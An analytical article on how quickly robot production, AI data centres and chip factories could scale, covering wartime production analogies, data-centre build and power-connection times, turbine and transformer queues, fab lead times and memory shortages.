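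But many robots may not need such hands. Denain and Rivière expect early demand to come from warehouses, logistics and light manufacturing, where a simpler hand is often enough. They also point out that better software can make up for simple hardware, citing the robotics company Physical Intelligence, whose robots do precise tasks with plain grippers. Some jobs, such as connecting wiring inside another robot, may well still require fingers.

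### How fast production grew in past demand shocks

Counting parts doesn't show how quickly suppliers could make more of them, so Denain and Rivière look at cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a complicated product. They compare the annual multiplier (one year's production divided by the previous year's) before and after each shock. The last column divides the multiplier after the shock by the one before it.

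| Case | Before the shock | After the shock | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

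They conclude that a shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range excludes synthetic rubber, which was far above it, and drones, which were below it. The synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing, and the United States still needed four years and huge amounts of government money to build it.

The drone growth figure of only 32% a year is hard to reconcile with output in Ukraine, where makers started in small workshops and production passed 2 million drones a year. The figure may cover a much wider category than the small drones that pilots fly through a camera feed. Ukraine's experience still shows that producers can sometimes expand without waiting for large factories.

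Quadruped production doubles every ten months, so it grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 at the low end and 2.2 at the high end gives growth by a factor of 3.2 to 5.1 a year, or a doubling time of about five to seven months. Denain and Rivière give five to eight months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones.

The method makes the strong assumption that a shock multiplies growth by the same factor in slow industries as in fast ones, and it isn't clear that this holds. Production of arms has grown about 9% a year, and the method would put its growth after a shock at between 53% and 140%. In the two cases where production had been flat, shells and rubber, the acceleration was 1.7 in one and 4.7 in the other.

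Wartime production may also be a misleading guide to robot production. A machine that could do most manual work might be worth far more than any weapon in the table, so investors could put in more money and companies would try harder to remove each bottleneck, which would make growth faster. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, and American car factories switched to military vehicles. A robot company can't order a gearbox maker to drop its other customers, though it can outbid them. Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether the historical cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

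### What a shock at the end of 2027 could produce by 2030

To get numbers for 2030, Denain and Rivière suppose that robots suddenly become much more useful at the end of 2027. They assume that by then humanoid production will have reached about 200,000 a year and its growth will have slowed to a doubling every nine months. This fits the latest figures well, since production of 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026 would reach about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027 if it doubled every nine months.

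Doubling every nine months means multiplying by about 2.5 each year. With the historical acceleration, the yearly factor becomes 3.5 to 5.5. Three years at that faster rate would raise output from 200,000 robots a year to about 9 to 34 million, rounded to 10 to 30 million.

They get lower numbers when they look at factories and parts.

| Kind of robot | From historical cases | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard |
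|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | About 20 million |
| Drones | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

These are yearly rates at the end of 2030, so factories would make fewer robots than that during the year. If humanoid production grew at a constant percentage rate from 2.5 million to 10 million a year over 2030, factories would make about 5.4 million that year.

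For humanoids, most of the gap between the two methods comes from the first year. In the historical calculation, growth speeds up as soon as the shock arrives. But even in China a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build, and suppliers also need time to expand, so Denain and Rivière expect companies to spend much of 2028 building capacity. That leaves about two years of growth at full speed. If production stayed at 200,000 throughout 2028 and then grew by the historical multipliers for two years, it would reach 2.5 to 6 million. If it instead followed its old trend in 2028 and then grew by the same multipliers, it would reach 6 to 15 million.

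Reducers make the upper end hard to reach. The 5 to 15 million humanoids that suppliers could support after a shock depend on a 10- to 30-fold increase in reducer output. Over three years, output would have to grow 2.2- to 3.1-fold each year. American wartime fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year, so reaching the top of the range would require reducer makers to expand slightly faster than aircraft factories did then. Denain and Rivière think that more than 15 million would take unusual success with reducers and probably simple hands too. The lower range of 1.5 to 3 million is much safer because it needs little more expansion than suppliers already plan.

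Output of quadrupeds could grow further because they are simpler to make and use fewer small reducers. Drone makers could increase output within the first year because they depend less on special factories. Propellers, and possibly chips, would eventually be their main constraint.

Most forecasts for 2030 without a shock are well below all of these numbers. IDC's forecast of 750,000 humanoids is half the lowest figure for a shock. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China, not counting prototypes or robots that companies keep for themselves, according to an article on the website of the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters were more bullish, putting total sales of humanoids for household tasks at 3.47 million before 2031. Steady growth to IDC's figure would mean only about 1.5 million humanoids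 of every kind from 2026 to 2030, so their estimate probably allows for something like a shock.

Both of Denain and Rivière's methods leave out robots that build robots, which could later speed up production by helping to build factories and make parts. Counterpoint reports that Tesla and Figure plan to use robots on their production lines. If a humanoid could do as much work as a person, about 1% of a year's output of 10 million could replace the 120,000 operators in Denain and Rivière's highest estimate. But those operators only assemble the robots, and other people would still have to make the reducers.

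## How long it takes to build an AI data centre and power it

Three of the largest AI data centres in the United States started running their first chips 8 to 17 months after work began on the land, and took 15 to 29 months to reach a gigawatt of power. By comparison, Denain and Rivière allow two years or more for a new robot factory in most Western countries. The data centre figures exclude time spent waiting for electricity before work starts, which in much of the United States is longer than the construction.

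### What one gigawatt means

A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). It is roughly the average electricity use of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. In an AI data centre, most of the power goes to the chips. A rack, a cabinet about two metres tall, can hold 72 of Nvidia's AI chips and use more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. A gigawatt site might hold about 350,000 of these chips in nearly 5,000 racks.

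Companies and analysts measure the size of a data centre in two ways. IT power is the capacity needed for the computing equipment alone, while facility power also includes cooling and other overheads. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, facility power is normally 1.2 times IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for most others. A site with 1 GW of facility power therefore has about 710 to 830 MW for computing. A company that announces "a gigawatt" could mean either measure. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI.

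Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of this, and land, buildings, labour, power and cooling equipment for the other $14 billion. Chips and memory have long lead times, but when a site can open often depends on the cheaper, non-computing part of the project.

### The stages of a build

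Developers choose land mainly for the power they can get there. Texas is popular because it has plenty of natural gas and relatively light regulation. Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's first Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received a permit for a 360 MW gas plant six days after applying, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a research company that tracks energy and data-centre projects.

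The developer also needs an agreement with the local utility, unless it plans to generate all its own electricity. The utility has to work out whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, and it may have to build more. The developer can design the site and order equipment in the meantime, but it risks finishing the building before power is available.

Builders then put up the shell, which takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, according to *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). Some projects are much faster. In 2025 Meta installed chips inside climate-controlled tents before the permanent buildings were ready. *Data Center Construction Trends* (SynMax, 2026), a satellite study of 138 American projects, found that this was the fastest project of the year. But Meta's 11 projects took longer than the industry average overall, so the speed probably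 had more to do with the tents than with the company.

Crews can install much of the electrical and cooling equipment while others finish the building. Transformers lower the voltage of the incoming power, and batteries and diesel generators provide backup. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips carries their heat to a water system, and large outdoor chillers or cooling towers release that heat. Robots do little of this work so far, and about 3,000 people were working at Abilene in July 2025.

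Racks of chips come next. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, began delivering them to the first building in June 2025, and that building was fully running by late September. Engineers also have to commission each building, which means testing its power, cooling and network before it takes a full load. They do this in phases, so one building can earn money while the next has no chillers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows the same pattern elsewhere, such as at Meta's site in Aiken, which went from 69 to 129 MW in a single step in November 2026.

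SynMax found that the median project due in 2025 came online about five months faster than older planning models assumed, and that large projects were no slower than small ones. It attributes the speed to standard designs and prefabricated power equipment. SynMax sells construction forecasts, so it has an interest in showing that older models are wrong. Its finding also covers only projects that broke ground.

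### How Epoch AI measures build times

Epoch AI counts build time from when satellite images or permits show that land clearing or construction has begun. Its *Methodology* explains that free, low-resolution images are frequent enough to show when crews clear land and finish roofs. Sharper images are less frequent, but they show the cooling equipment, from which analysts can estimate how much power the site could use.

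Epoch AI records a site as first operational when there is evidence that it is drawing power, or that a building is finished and has its power and cooling equipment. Without better evidence, it assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if equipment is still missing. The one-gigawatt milestone is the first date when the whole site's facility power reaches 1 GW, even if more buildings are still under construction.

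These dates are all approximate. Actual cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model estimates, although the errors have been smaller where Epoch AI could check. It reports that about 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 1,000 MW could easily be at 750 MW or 1,300 MW.

In November 2025 Epoch AI reported that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to 1 GW. No site had reached 1 GW yet, so all of these times depended on projections. The shortest was for Colossus 2, which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), expected to build in one year. In its newsletter that month, Epoch AI (2025) said building a gigawatt data centre could take two years or less.

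### Which sites met their 2026 dates

Epoch AI projected that five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power during 2026, and three have done so. The table combines those projections with dates from Epoch AI's pages *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. These pages give IT power, so the 1 GW dates are based on the usual conversion to facility power, except for Abilene's, which is based on the site's reported total.

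| Site | Land clearing | First operational | 1 GW, as projected | 1 GW, as estimated | From clearing to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 | By mid-June 2026 | About 15 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 | About 25 months |
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 | July 2026 | About November 2026 | About 29 months |

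All three were two to four months late, even though the projections were less than a year old. The other two were Meta's Prometheus site, which Epoch AI had expected to reach 1 GW by May, and Microsoft's site at Fayetteville, near Atlanta, which it had expected to reach 1 GW by March. In late November, Prometheus had 676 MW of IT power and Fayetteville had 636 MW, which would be less than 1 GW of facility power even at the higher conversion rate. Epoch AI had described Fayetteville as a borderline case from the start.

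Only Colossus 2 took less than two years, and it had two big advantages. xAI started with a building of about a million square feet from 2023, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. It also bought the site of an old power plant just across the state line in Mississippi and filled it with gas turbines on trailers. Colossus 2 had 239 MW of IT power in October 2025, 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June.

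Musk's announced dates for Colossus 2 are much earlier than outside estimates. In January 2026 he called it the first gigawatt training cluster in the world (Teslarati, *Elon Musk's xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online*). Epoch AI estimates it had only 239 MW that month, and 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling. Musk also promised 1.5 GW by April, which Epoch AI now expects in early 2027.

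At Abilene, Crusoe finished the first buildings quickly and then slowed down. It began work on the third and fourth buildings in March 2025 and planned to finish them a year later. Epoch AI estimates that they started operating in late May 2026, but Cleanview reported in June that they were still not online. Six of the eight buildings were ready by September, with about 0.9 GW of facility power in total. The date for the last two is an estimate based on the pace of the earlier buildings.

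Power doesn't seem to explain all of this delay. In March 2026 satellite images showed an on-site power plant that looked complete, next to two finished buildings that weren't yet fully operational. By late July the main substation also looked complete, but crews were still fitting out the last four buildings. Even outsiders who watch the site closely can misjudge when a building becomes operational. In April Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as operational, but Epoch AI later changed the date for two of them to May because Oracle had said that only 200 MW was running.

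Build times also depend on the starting date used. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) says that construction at New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, began in September 2024. Counting from then, the site took about 18 months to reach a gigawatt, seven months less than counting from when crews cleared the land. Cleanview gives 12 months for Abilene's first two buildings because it counts from when the structures started to go up, while Epoch AI counts 16 months from land clearing to the first building.

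### Why the first Colossus is a poor comparison

xAI made its first data centre, Colossus 1, by converting a factory in Memphis that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux, so the land, the shell and an industrial site with road access were already there. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of the conversion to late April 2024. People often cite the project as proof that a company can build a data centre in 122 days, a job xAI had heard would take two years, but the 122 days didn't include putting up a new building.

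The data centre was also much smaller, with 139 MW of IT power at the start of September 2024, about a fifth of what a gigawatt site needs. It took until July 2025 to reach 340 MW. To avoid waiting for the utility, xAI brought in mobile gas turbines. Aerial photographs showed 35 of them at the peak, although the site's original permit was for 15. Grid power later let xAI remove many of them.

122 days is therefore a good estimate of how long a company needs to fill an existing building with chips if it brings its own power. Colossus 2, also in an existing building, took nearly eight months to reach its first 239 MW. Abilene, built on empty land, took 16 months to open its first 103 MW.

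### How long developers wait for power

The average wait for power in the United States is four years, according to a report by the property firm JLL that Lovely cites. That is at least twice as long as it takes to build the shell. In Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than almost anywhere else, the wait grew between 2022 and 2024 from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview. Ohio's largest utility stopped taking new requests for a while. JLL estimates that a new 50 MW site would wait about 8 years for power in London and 10 in Amsterdam, according to Archdesk, a construction-software company.

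Epoch AI's build times don't include these waits. New Carlisle gets its power from the grid and reached a gigawatt about seven months before Abilene, which relied heavily on its own gas plant. Cleanview takes this as a sign that generating power on site may not be faster. But the comparison starts when crews cleared the land, and Amazon may have arranged New Carlisle's grid connection long before that. If it spent two years on this before clearing the land, the total lead time was more than four years.

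Some grid connections also need new transmission lines, which take about a decade, according to neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. A line that a utility starts planning today would therefore probably be too late for any data centre now under construction. A typical solar, wind or battery project takes about five years, including permits and grid studies.

Turbines for gas plants are also in short supply. Most large plants use combined-cycle turbines, which capture waste heat to make extra electricity, and Cleanview puts the longest waits for these at seven years. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that GE Vernova, one of the three biggest makers, was taking reservations in July for delivery in 2031. Its backlog had grown by 16 GW in three months.

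Large transformers are scarce too. A survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025 found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that raise the voltage of electricity leaving a power plant, according to POWER Magazine. By May 2026 the longest waits for high-capacity units had reached four years, according to pv magazine (2026). American factories can't meet the demand, and E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* reports an estimate that imports would supply 80% of large high-voltage units in a single year.

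### How much of the wait is a queue

Suppliers can clear a queue of orders if they expand enough, but each machine still takes as long to make. Most of the wait for a GE Vernova turbine is time in the queue. The company aimed to be able to make 20 GW of turbines a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Utility Dive. At that rate, a backlog of 116 GW would take almost six years to clear, or less than three if the company could immediately double its output.

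The queue is still growing. GE Vernova signed agreements for 52 GW in the first nine months of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). That is about 70 GW a year, so the queue would keep growing even if output doubled. Some of these agreements are only reservations, and customers may cancel them if the AI boom slows.

Turbine makers have been slow to respond because they expanded for a gas boom in the early 2000s and then demand collapsed. In late 2025 GE Vernova saw no reason to make more than 20 GW of turbines a year. Higher prices may have changed this. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) describes buyers reserving factory slots years in advance. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that by September 2026 GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power were all expanding production,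 and the Italian maker Ansaldo was returning to the American market.

Past waits for transformers give a rough idea of how long they take to make. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* reports an average wait of about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. Some of the 2021 wait was probably a queue, so making an average transformer should take no more than about 50 weeks. The extra 70 weeks in 2024 came mostly from a backlog of orders, along with shortages of materials. The largest transformers may take longer to make, so queueing could be a smaller share of their total wait.

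Such a queue can shrink, as the one for smaller transformers has. The average wait for distribution transformers, which serve local customers, fell from more than 100 weeks in 2023 to about 30, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey cited by Giga Energy, which sells electrical equipment. Giga Energy warns that the average includes small pole-mounted units, which a large data centre can't use. The fall still suggests that the shortage caused at least 70 of those 100 weeks.

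More factories would do less to shorten the wait for a grid connection. Utilities need transformers, but they also have to study each request, get permits and sometimes build lines across many people's land. Part of the delay may come from requests for projects that will never be built. SynMax found that developers had announced nearly 600 American projects for 2026, totalling more than 30 GW. By April, only about 200 of them, totalling around 10 GW, seemed likely to open that year. If the same is true of connection requests, utilities could shorten the queue by removing requests for the projects least likely to be built.

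### What it costs to generate power on site

Developers can avoid much of the wait by building their own power plants. They often choose smaller machines, which come from different production lines than the large combined-cycle turbines. For Abilene, Crusoe bought 29 turbines based on aircraft engines, which together can supply more than a gigawatt. At another Stargate site in Texas, the developer ordered more than 670 piston engines. At the New Mexico site, the plan is to use 2.45 GW of fuel cells.

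This works less well as more companies do it. Cleanview says waits for the aircraft-derived turbines also grew quickly once data-centre developers started buying them. Early buyers such as xAI could get machines that later buyers now have to wait for.

Powering a data centre with its own gas plants is also expensive. Crusoe's chief executive has said its data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips. Cleanview compares this with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical building with a power connection. The extra $8 billion to $10 billion would add about a fifth to the $44 billion total for a complete gigawatt site.

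Companies may still find this worthwhile. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for computing at Colossus 1 and 2. The two sites together had about 1.3 GW of IT power in June 2026, so each gigawatt that Anthropic rents brings in at least about $11.5 billion a year. The owner has to cover fuel and chip depreciation out of that, but the revenue from opening two years earlier could plausibly pay for the power plant.

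On-site plants can also be less reliable. During its first winter, Abilene went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to reporting that Cleanview cites. Colossus 2 had no grid connection in May 2026 and ran on about 59 mobile turbines. Mississippi's regulator exempts the turbines from permits for up to a year because they sit on trailers.

Legal challenges to these plants have had little measurable effect on the largest sites so far. Civil-rights and environmental groups sued over the Mississippi turbines in April 2026, but Colossus 2 nearly doubled its capacity by mid-June. In March, New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline for the Stargate site there. Epoch AI projected in both April and November that the site would be complete in 2028.

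### The largest sites and what comes next

Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data centre in late November 2026, with 1,246 MW of IT power. New Carlisle was second with 1,037 MW and had been first on Epoch AI's list earlier in the month. The 99 sites Epoch AI covers have 15.7 GW of IT power, and their total facility power is 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

The record power capacity for a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The projects now under construction suggest that this growth will slow. The largest is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be over 4,000 MW by then. An unannounced site could still beat Fairwater, but it would have to go from bare land to more than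 2,000 MW in about 18 months. Colossus 2 started with an existing building and took 15 months to reach half that capacity.

Even the Fairwater date may be too early. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the site to be fully operational by September 2027, and it has since pushed that date back by at least seven months.

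## Chip factories and the lead times behind computing capacity

A finished data centre can't do any computing until it has chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, but Epoch AI estimates that it has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Chips come from factories called fabs, which often take longer to build than data centres. Fabs need machines that can take more than a year to arrive.

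### How long it takes to build a fab

A fab makes many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, building up the circuits in layers. It prints the finest layers of an advanced chip with lithography machines that project the pattern using extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows very small details. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. It can produce about 65 a year, and Epoch AI puts the wait for its equipment at around 12 to 18 months.

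If ASML kept making 65 machines a year, the world's stock of them would grow by a smaller percentage each year. For the stock to keep doubling every year, ASML and the companies that make its mirrors and lasers would have to double their output every year too.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, expected its Arizona plant to take about three years to build, slightly longer than the usual two and a half for American chip factories in the 2010s. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of about 1.8 years in Taiwan and 2.0 in the United States.

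These times leave out permits and planning. Epoch AI estimates a lead time of four to five years for a new advanced fab when both are included. Adding equipment to an existing fab takes about two years.

A new production line also starts with a low yield, which is the share of chips on each wafer that work. If a wafer has room for 60 large chips and 40% of them work, the fab gets 24 good chips from it. At a yield of 80% it gets 48, so output doubles without any new machines. Epoch AI's two-year figure for an upgrade includes the 12 to 18 months it takes to get the equipment delivered, which leaves 6 to 12 months to install it and raise the yield. A new fab with new staff could well take longer.

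### Why Epoch AI expected growth to slow

In 2025 Epoch AI used these lead times to argue that growth in computing power would soon slow. A company that wanted 1,000 times as much computing power could in theory order it all at once, but Epoch AI thinks investors would refuse to fund this because nobody knows whether it would pay for itself. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

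Epoch AI expects investors to pay for perhaps ten times as much computing power, wait to see what it earns, and then decide whether to pay for another tenfold increase. Larger projects take longer to get running, so investors have to wait longer to see the earnings.

| What the AI company needs | Its investment in computing | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| To rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
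| To buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Cloud companies will rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips, sometimes within hours. A company that wants tens of thousands usually buys them, which takes tens of weeks. Hundreds of thousands of chips often need a new building. An investment of $300 billion might pay for tens or hundreds of millions of chips, but in 2024 TSMC made one to two million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. Upgrading existing fabs may not be enough to fill an order that large.

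The overall lead time for computing capacity grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in investment. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, whose computing power was probably worth more than $15 billion in 2025 and was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate it would be worth a trillion dollars by around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

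The delay is so long because each round of expansion takes longer than the one before. Suppose OpenAI multiplies its computing power by 2.2 in each round, and the first round takes a year. A tenfold increase in computing power adds a year to the length of a round, so a 2.2-fold increase adds about 0.34 years (log₁₀ 2.2 ≈ 0.34). The first five rounds then take 1, 1.34, 1.68, 2.03 and 2.37 years. OpenAI needs slightly more than five rounds to reach a trillion dollars, which takes about nine years, instead of a little over five if every round took a year.

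This result depends heavily on how fast lead times grow. Elsewhere in the article, Epoch AI assumes they grow by eight months for each tenfold step and says four months is plausible. In the simple calculation above, eight months would bring the date forward to 2033 and four months to 2032. Epoch AI also admits there is little evidence on how much companies could shorten lead times by spending more.

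*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life. On these figures, its owner should be willing to pay at least double the usual American electricity price to open a year sooner.

### What has happened since

According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, and the worldwide total will be almost $1 trillion. This spending is far above the $300 billion at which new fabs would be needed in Epoch AI's table, but the table describes a single AI company, and this spending is spread across many.

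Growth in sales of AI computing power has not clearly slowed since 2024. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since then. It grew about sixfold in 2023, but that year was unusual because companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. There are some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the slowdown is not statistically significant. It could also be a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia has only recently started shipping its new Rubin chips and Epoch AI had recorded no sales of them by the end of July.

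The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The stock has grown faster than annual sales, which have been growing 2.5-fold a year, because the surge of 2023 left sales very large compared with the existing stock. If sales keep growing at the same rate, growth in the stock should slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

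The leading AI companies have expanded faster than the industry as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. For comparison, the lead-time argument started from growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, which falls to about 1.8-fold in the second round of the simple calculation.

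AI companies can do this partly because they still use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so they can rent or buy a larger share of what others have built. That capacity still had a lead time, but another company started the wait years earlier. AI companies' share can't keep growing forever. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, which would raise OpenAI's share by a third in a year. If a company started with a tenth of the world's computing power and its share grew at that rate, it would have all of it in eight years.

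Investors have also been less cautious than the argument assumed. Epoch AI concluded in an August 2026 study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

But it is too early to say Epoch AI was wrong. The sales figures since 2024 cover less time than it takes to plan and open a new fab, so they mostly show how much the industry can get out of fabs it had already built or started, which can be a lot. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter of 2026 (Somala and You, 2026, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). Nobody can build a fab in a quarter, so Broadcom must have used capacity that already existed or was about to open. It shipped only about 65% more chips, and the rest of the increase came from a more powerful design.

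The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten. Better chips therefore account for a substantial part of the growth, and the number of chip factories doesn't have to rise nearly as fast as computing capacity.

### Memory and the shortage of chips

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. The gap comes from Li's index of chip performance, which counts memory and the links between chips as well as the speed of calculation (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li, 2026).

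Memory affects how fast a language model can answer a request. The model first processes the whole input at once, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast the chips can calculate. It then produces the answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time. For each token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with stored data about all the text so far, so the speed of this stage depends mainly on how fast the memory can deliver data. Agents often work with very long inputs, so their chips have much more data to fetch.

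Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, running a large open model, could have produced about 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 with inputs of 8,000 tokens. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, they could have produced only about 500 million. Epoch AI puts worldwide demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Demand is growing about tenfold a year, faster than even the 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents.

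These demand figures are rough, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large their models are, and many requests may go to small ones. Higher prices would also reduce demand. Even so, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, says that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

Newer chips also have more memory. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, and a rack of the later GB300 has 20.7 terabytes, about as much as 1,300 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. AI companies are therefore competing with the makers of ordinary electronics for memory.

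AI companies can get more memory by outbidding phone and computer makers, which is much quicker than waiting for a new fab, but they can't do this for long. If they already bought half of the world's memory, buying the other half would only double their supply. At the current growth in computing power sold, they would need all of it within about nine months, unless engineers found ways to use less memory for each calculation. After that, their supply could grow only as fast as total memory production.

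Chipmakers don't seem to be expanding very quickly. According to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, the chip market is growing by only 11% a year in constant dollars, with most of the growth in sales coming from higher prices. TechInsights attributes the price rise partly to the shortage, but also to the end of Moore's law (the long trend towards denser and cheaper chips) and the rise of the giant cloud companies. Growth in chipmaking equipment is also low despite the shortage, which may be because chipmakers fear a crash, as turbine makers did, or because they can't get machines any faster. High prices have not yet led to anything like a yearly doubling of factories.

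### Whether chips would hold back an automated economy

These lead times are for an industry that people run. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* includes chip factories in the loop of robots building robots, because the chips go into AI systems that design better robots. If new chip factories took much longer to build than everything else, they could slow the whole loop.

Commenters on Binder's first post in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which calculates how fast such an economy could grow, disagreed about this. One suggested that advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling all physical capital every year with current technology. He or she still expected fast growth overall, but thought the problem deserved a proper analysis.

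Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a sector with long lead times can make up for them by being larger. The commenter wasn't convinced, because even an enormous increase in spending might not speed up such a complicated industry. The shortage might also come only after, say, four doublings.

Binder's claim about cost looks right under the central assumptions. In the model, $425,000 of data-centre capital does the work of about 130 people, or roughly $3,300 per worker, and chips make up about half of that. The model also includes about $34 trillion of buildings, equipment and infrastructure in the United States, or around $200,000 per worker. The computing needed to replace a worker would therefore add less than 2% to the capital per worker.

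The weak point is the estimate Binder uses for the computing needed to match a human brain, which has a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000. If the true figure were 100 times the central estimate, computing would cost $330,000 per worker, more than all other capital combined. Binder accepts that very high computing costs could slow growth considerably, but expects them to fall quickly as AI systems become more efficient.

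The reply about lead times is harder to assess. Suppose a fab takes three years to build and the number of fabs has to double every year. For each fab running today, eight must be running in three years, so seven must already be under construction. An economy that had long been growing this way could afford to build that many, because chips would be a small part of its costs.

Today's industry is far from that position. To reach it, ASML would have to deliver seven times as many EUV machines in three years as the world's fabs now have, unless each machine became more productive. Even if customers paid more for the machines, ASML and its suppliers would need time to expand. A larger sector can offset long lead times only once it has been built.

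Binder recognises this distinction. The first post is about an economy already organised to grow as fast as possible, and a later one covers the transition from today's economy. Its results left Binder sceptical that chips would delay the transition either. But Binder had not studied chips in detail, and acknowledged that the model could hide a bottleneck because it groups chips into a larger sector.

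Another commenter pointed out that the problem may apply only to the most advanced chips, since older kinds don't need EUV machines and their production would be easier to scale up. That would help supply the simple chips in motors and sensors. Older chips could also run AI models, but they would use more electricity for the same work.

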